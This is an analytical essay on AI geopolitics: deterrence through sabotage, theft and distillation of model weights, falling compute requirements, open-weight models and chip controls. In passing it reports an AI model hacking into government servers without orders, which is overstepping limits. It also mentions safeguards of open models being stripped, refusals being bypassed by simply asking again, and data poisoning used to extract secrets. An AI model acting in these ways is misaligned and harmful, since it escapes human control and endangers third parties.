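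Official statements have been much milder. In its March 6 cyber strategy, the White House promises to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption", according to Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*. In May, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Neither government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, so for now MAIM is a theory about what they might do.

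### What easy break-ins change

Cyber offense dominance appears to make MAIM work better. If their hackers can enter most networks, governments can see how far a rival's AI project has got and damage it without missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the threat would rest on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

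The same access also lets them steal. Lohn describes cyberattack as a "lesser included case" of espionage, meaning roughly that an intruder with enough access to spy can usually do damage too. A government whose hackers have reached a rival's weights can therefore copy them, corrupt them or do both. Past behavior suggests that it will copy them. Lohn told a US commission on China (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026) that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring American technology. Stokes's report likewise advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

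Wildeford and Delaney see theft of AI models as one reason no country may get far enough ahead to dominate. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their essay that theft is itself a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. It does, but it also leaves the project running and gives a second government the model.

### Restraint, sabotage or theft?

A small example with invented numbers shows when each choice makes sense. Country A has started a project with a 40% chance of giving it dominance, which would cost country B 100 units. B's result is

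value of a stolen copy − cost of the operation − chance that A dominates × harm to B.

If B does nothing, it can expect to lose 40. Suppose security is weak. If B sabotages A, it loses 15, counting the risk of retaliation, but cuts A's chance to 10%, for a total of −25. If B steals the model, it loses 5 but gains a copy worth 15. Theft also reduces the harm from 100 to 30, because B now has nearly the same model, so the total is −2.

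| Situation | Restraint | Sabotage | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races, security is strong | **−40** | −55 | −46 |
| A races, security is weak | −40 | −25 | **−2** |
| Same, but B has few chips | −40 | **−25** | −36 |
| Same, but B mainly fears that A will lose control of its AI | −40 | **−25** | −30 |
| A keeps an agreement, security is weak | 0 | −15 | **+10** |
| Same, with an expected penalty of 20 for any attack | **0** | −35 | −10 |

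In the first row, sabotage costs 25 and lowers A's chance only to 30%, while theft costs 15 and succeeds one time in five. If B has few chips, its copy of the model is worth only 5 and reduces the harm only to 90. If B fears an accident, a copy doesn't reduce the harm at all.

For A, suppose the project costs 15, dominance is worth 100, and the model will also earn 10 in ordinary business. If B leaves the project alone, A has a 40% chance of dominance and can expect 40 + 10 − 15 = 35. If B sabotages it, A's chance of dominance falls to 10% and A loses the business income too, which leaves 10 − 15 = −5. If B steals the model, dominance is worth only 30 to A, and A can expect 12 + 10 − 15 = 7.

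A would therefore stop if it expected sabotage, but not if it expected theft. When security is weak and B has plenty of chips, A can work out that B would rather steal, so B's threat of sabotage isn't believable. Limiting B's chip supply would make the threat more believable, because B couldn't use what it stole, but it would also make actual sabotage more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, which might choose preventive war if they lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development.

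The fifth row is a problem for any treaty because even if A keeps its promises, B gains by stealing the models A is still allowed to have. B holds back only if it expects a penalty of more than 10, and theft is hard to punish.

### Who strikes first?

Secret access to a network doesn't last. If defenders have a 10% chance each month of finding and removing the tools a rival has hidden in a data center, the tools have only a 28% chance of surviving a year. A government that wants to keep sabotage in reserve may therefore feel pressure to attack before it loses the option. Five separate ways in would give it an 81% chance of still having at least one after a year, but only if defenders find each one independently of the others. One thorough security review, or a move to new software, could close them all.

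In a nuclear standoff, the fear of retaliation works against a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. A first strike pays only if its prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the up-front cost. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the prize must exceed 9,100 if the strike has a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, but only about 122 if the chance is 90%. The paper argues that a race to AGI offers no such protection, because the winner would be too far ahead for anyone to strike back.

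That describes the end of the race. Before then, a country whose data center has been wrecked can still retaliate with missiles and hackers, so striking first doesn't protect the attacker's own projects. This weakens the spiral that Arnold fears, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. The protection may not last, because as armies come to depend on AI to run their cyberattacks, destroying the enemy's data centers would partly disarm it and increase the advantage of striking first.

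Misunderstandings could also start a conflict. A defender who finds a rival's hidden software can't easily tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. Sometimes an AI model breaks in without anyone ordering it to. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) recounts the news in September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Had the servers belonged to a Chinese AI project, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for the start of an attack.

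The same hackers can attack the equipment that monitors a treaty. If a camera or network tap fails, the other side may suspect that the host country is hiding a race for superintelligence. The inquiry outlined in the previous section would take up to three weeks to determine whether the cause was cheating or a fault, and a government that thinks it has only days to act will not wait that long.

### Can the threat support an agreement?

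Game theory gives no single answer on whether the United States and China would cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a simple model in which the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as AI that nobody controls. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint is rational for each state. Much depends on whether leaders fear a shared catastrophe more than a rival's victory, which no model can determine.

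Sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement, because deterrence has to reward restraint as well as punish racing. If a state stops its project but can't prove it, its rival may attack anyway, and the state has gained nothing by stopping. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also noticed that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. Verification helps a state prove that it has stopped, but the agreement also has to offer something in return for stopping, such as equal limits on the rival or a share in the benefits of permitted AI.

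The threat of sabotage could be more useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement with an earlier red line. Abecassis suggests drawing the line at advanced chip factories or at the concentration of chips in data centers, before anyone trains the dangerous model. Inspectors can count chips, and satellites can often spot a large data center during construction. If a government refuses to let inspectors into such a site, other governments have months to demand access, impose sanctions and finally disable it. They don't have to judge how capable a model is, and there are no finished weights to steal. War would still be a risk, since bombing even an empty building in a nuclear-armed country could start one. The approach also works less well against sites too small for satellites to find.

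An agreement would have to limit sabotage as well as authorize it. Governments could promise not to enter declared data centers or interfere with monitoring equipment, and agree to use force only against a site whose owner has refused inspection. Hackers might secretly break these promises, but without them every intrusion could pass as legitimate deterrence.

Leaving data centers open to sabotage also conflicts with protecting the weights inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja ask governments not to harden AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But a developer that leaves its networks open makes theft easy, and the worked example suggests that rivals would then steal the weights instead of sabotaging the project. A better compromise would be to secure the network but keep the building above ground and its power lines exposed. In an emergency, a rival could still stop the data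 center by cutting its power, but that wouldn't give the rival a copy of the model.

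## What do physical controls achieve once weights and methods have spread?

Cutting a data center's power stops the models running there but not copies elsewhere. Hackers may have stolen the weights, a researcher may have taken the methods to a new employer, or customers may have trained their own models on the outputs they bought. Some developers publish their weights. A government can't undo any of this, but it can still count or withhold chips.

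### Running a stolen model

A thief who has the weights can use the model at once, without a training run. RAND adds that the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. But the thief still needs chips to run the model. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, so this estimate uses Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published. Woodward and Rogoyski give its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three servers of eight chips could hold one copy and leave about half a terabyte for working data. At the smuggling price mentioned earlier, the 24 chips would cost about $740,000. They would draw about 34 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect.

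One copy can work on many tasks at once. Cankaya and colleagues assumed that a busy chip produces 2,000 tokens per second. The table uses 200 because Kimi K3 is very large. It also uses a rate of 50 tokens per second for each AI agent. The results could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Stock of chips | H100 equivalents | Copies of the weights | Agents working at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers | 24 | 1 | 100 |
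| A small hidden site | 5,000 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data center | 81,000 | 3,400 | 320,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 1.2 million | 50,000 | 4.8 million |

Some harms require only the resources in the first row of the table. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that a simulated attack on a company network using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Three servers could complete about four such runs a day. Someone who wants help making a pathogen may need only a few conversations with a model.

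Other harms need far more chips. Suppose a government wants a model to read 2,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people. At the table's rate, that takes about 116,000 chips. Reading text takes less compute than writing it, so the real number would be lower, but the government would still need a large data center.

Automated AI research falls in between. A hidden site could run thousands of AI researchers, but they would also need chips for their experiments. Chips are scarce even for lawful uses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. A state that runs a stolen model on a large scale therefore has to divert chips from other uses.

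### How methods leak

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights lists 44 ways to steal them. Six are not in RAND's earlier work on model weights, mostly because people can pass on an idea by talking or by letting someone see a screen. A spy might draw out an employee in casual conversation, question a former employee, watch an office from outside or inside, or look over someone's shoulder on a train. An attacker could also poison training data so that a model later reveals its developer's secrets.

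The 20 experts RAND consulted consistently ranked human spying as the most serious threat. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A company can't lock a method away like a file, because many engineers need to know it to use it.

The main defense is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. RAND's measures against leading states include shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Such rules would slow research, and people who already know the methods could still leave.

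Stolen methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights because they don't give the thief a working model, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND's example is the theft, before publication, of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Using a stolen method takes chips, data and good engineers, but a group without them could still sell the method to a government that has them.

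### How fast the computing requirement falls

From 2012 to 2023, according to RAND, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a result costs C today, its cost after t months is

C × 2^(−t ÷ 8).

The compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 10²⁵. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a hidden site with 5,000 chips would need 19 months for the larger run and two months for the smaller one.

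The eight-month figure is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the original estimate, based on 231 language models, as 8.4 months with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it alongside two other estimates, both with halving times between six and eight months.

Other recent work puts the pace much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. The 60× figure depends on subjective weights for the different scores, and using the median instead gives 16× per year. The table applies these rates to a training run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

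| Yearly gain | Halving time | Compute needed in two years | Time on 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× (slow end of the 95% interval) | 14.3 months | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 months |
| 2.8× (RAND) | 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 weeks |
| 16× (MIRI, median) | 3 months | 4 × 10²³ | 2 days |
| 60× (MIRI, weighted mean) | 2 months | 3 × 10²² | 4 hours |

The fastest rate is probably higher than a developer could achieve alone, because MIRI's method counts anything that helps a later model match an old score, which would include training on a stronger model's answers. But a regulator who wants to know when others will reach a dangerous capability should count such help too.

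Very small developers may gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the value of these methods depends heavily on the scale of training. An earlier study had put the gain over a decade at about 22,000 times, but for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have been only 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware. However, a single H100 finishes a run of that size in 25 seconds, so the finding is reassuring about hobbyists but has little bearing on a state with 5,000 hidden chips.

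*The Closing Window* concludes that regulators have to keep lowering their compute thresholds and that dangerous training will eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough for such training. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second does about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. In about ten years at RAND's rate, or two and a half at MIRI's fastest, a year on that card would be enough to reproduce a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

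### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation needs even less hardware. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation contained 2,000 tokens, the copiers collected 32 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a student model that uses 50 billion parameters per token would need about 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's threshold. A hundred H100s could complete that training in three days.

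This assumes that the copier already has a good base model, which it can download for free. The student model also learns only what the answers reveal, and may need further training of its own to match the original. But chip controls hardly affect the copying itself. Blocking suspicious accounts may work better, as the delays to Chinese models described earlier suggest.

### Open weights

Most people who want a powerful model don't have to steal or copy one, because they can download an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open models with the best closed models available to the public. On December 3, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

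Other comparisons mostly find longer lags. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May, slightly more than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity, AISI found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten during most of 2025. Barry reported a similar result in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models for tests they can see.

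These delays limit what weight security can achieve. Even if a company protects a model perfectly, the public will probably have a model about as good within a year. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so someone who steals an unreleased model could gain a longer lead.

A government can withdraw a closed model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used one returned on July 1.

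Nobody can do that to an open model. Users can remove its safeguards, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Licenses don't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their license prohibited.

According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open models to encryption software, whose export the United States restricted in the 1990s. Academic papers and open-source code spread the knowledge anyway, and the government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. A US ban also would not cover the strongest open models, which are Chinese.

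Limits on data-center chips don't affect the smallest open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### Training without a large data center

Decentralized training could let a group that lacks one large site combine chips from many smaller ones. The difficulty is communication, because the chips have to keep sharing their updates to the model. At one byte per parameter, a full update to a trillion-parameter model is a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Newer methods reduce this traffic by compressing the updates and letting each site run many training steps before sharing them.

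Public projects have shown that this works on a modest scale. In 2024 the INTELLECT-1 project trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. In 2026 a larger project trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule of thumb. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, is a thousand times higher. If such projects never got more chips, better methods would take nearly seven years to close that gap at RAND's rate of improvement, or 20 months at MIRI's fastest rate.

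A government with its own hidden sites is more worrying than volunteers because it can choose fast connections and buy identical chips. Even if they lost 30% of their efficiency, the 20 hidden sites in Scher and Thiergart's example could together finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 38 days. According to Ansari, software that detects training becomes less accurate when a developer splits the work among several cloud providers.

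### Governing more than the model

Regulators often test a model before its release and base their rules on the results. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works less well as more of an AI system's ability comes from outside the model. They describe three main sources of such gains:

- Inference gain comes from spending more compute on each task, for instance by letting the model think longer or try several times.
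- Systems gain comes from tools and software around the model, such as a program that coordinates several agents.
- Asset gain comes from something the developer didn't have during testing, such as classified data.

A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more tokens. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which used 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens as Gemini 3, a generally better model, and beat it on several benchmarks. A developer who tests a model for a few weeks also can't anticipate everything its users will build around it.

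Tests of Kimi K3 support part of this argument. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. If attempts were independent, 22 tries with Kimi K3 would give a 90% chance of at least one success, about the same as two with a closed model that succeeds 70% of the time. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and real defenders might notice the failed attempts. More attempts also can't make up for a missing skill. In a separate test, Kimi K3 didn't gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

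Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still matters and want to supplement existing tests with governance of the companies that build AI systems, the permissions that agents receive, and the cloud providers that run them. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose own models are subject to pre-release testing, but the paper openly discusses the weaknesses of the alternatives. Rules for companies do little about open weights, for example, and cloud monitoring faces legal and technical obstacles.

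Monitoring may also miss small operations. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. An attack that uses 100 million tokens is less than one part in 400,000 of that traffic, so its volume alone won't reveal it.

Since all these layers can fail, Goemans and colleagues also recommend societal resilience, or making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. One of their examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to turn advice into a pathogen, whether the advice came from a stolen model, an open one or a textbook.

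For cyberattacks, resilience mostly means getting fixes to users faster. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Shipping each fix as soon as its code becomes public would leave attackers much less time to do this. AISI regards the months before open models catch up as preparation time for defenders, but many owners of old industrial equipment can't replace or patch it that quickly.

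### What a lead in chips still buys

Supporters of compute controls reply that better methods also help whoever has the most chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two effects of algorithmic progress: developers need less compute to reach an old capability, and they can achieve more with the compute they have. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, a single innovation has both effects. Researchers therefore often multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute. If a leader has 25 times as many chips as a follower and both become three times as efficient, the leader still has 25 times as much effective compute.

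The leader may even benefit more. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Developers with few chips would then make fewer such advances themselves, though they could still steal them.

The value of the lead depends on how quickly the follower reaches a level the leader has today. The delay in years is roughly

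log(gap in chips) ÷ log(yearly growth in the follower's effective compute).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year. The table compares a follower whose training compute grows at that rate with one whose chip supply the controls have frozen. It starts from a 25-fold gap, roughly the difference between Nvidia's and Huawei's production in 2026.

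| Yearly gain from better methods | Delay if the follower's compute grows fivefold a year | Delay if it doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 14 months | 35 months |
| 16× | 9 months | 14 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 9 months |

Strict controls add almost two years of delay at the slowest rate and less than three months at the fastest. Distillation or theft of the leader's weights could shorten these delays. Compute controls therefore suit a government that has a plan for the extra time, such as negotiating a treaty or repairing old software. In a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim described them as a way to gain a few more years, during which large companies and governments could use their better models for defense.

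A relative lead doesn't protect against a harm that requires only a fixed level of ability. If a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, it can still do so when a government laboratory has a much better model. The better model might speed up work on a vaccine, but that work would still take time. Physical controls can't keep such an ability from everyone for long once the weights are public or the methods have become cheap enough.

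Physical controls are much better at slowing the most advanced training, provided they also cover the leading developers. A frontier training run still needs more chips than most governments or companies can hide, even if they know the best methods. If a treaty caps everyone's chips, better methods will still advance the frontier, but more slowly than if developers kept adding hardware.

Chip limits can also restrict how widely a state or company uses AI, even after it has stolen the weights, but they become less effective over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year, and that better algorithms alone account for about a threefold drop. At that threefold rate, a chip limit that allows 20,000 agents today would allow 180,000 equally capable ones in two years. Governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds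 every year to hold the number steady.
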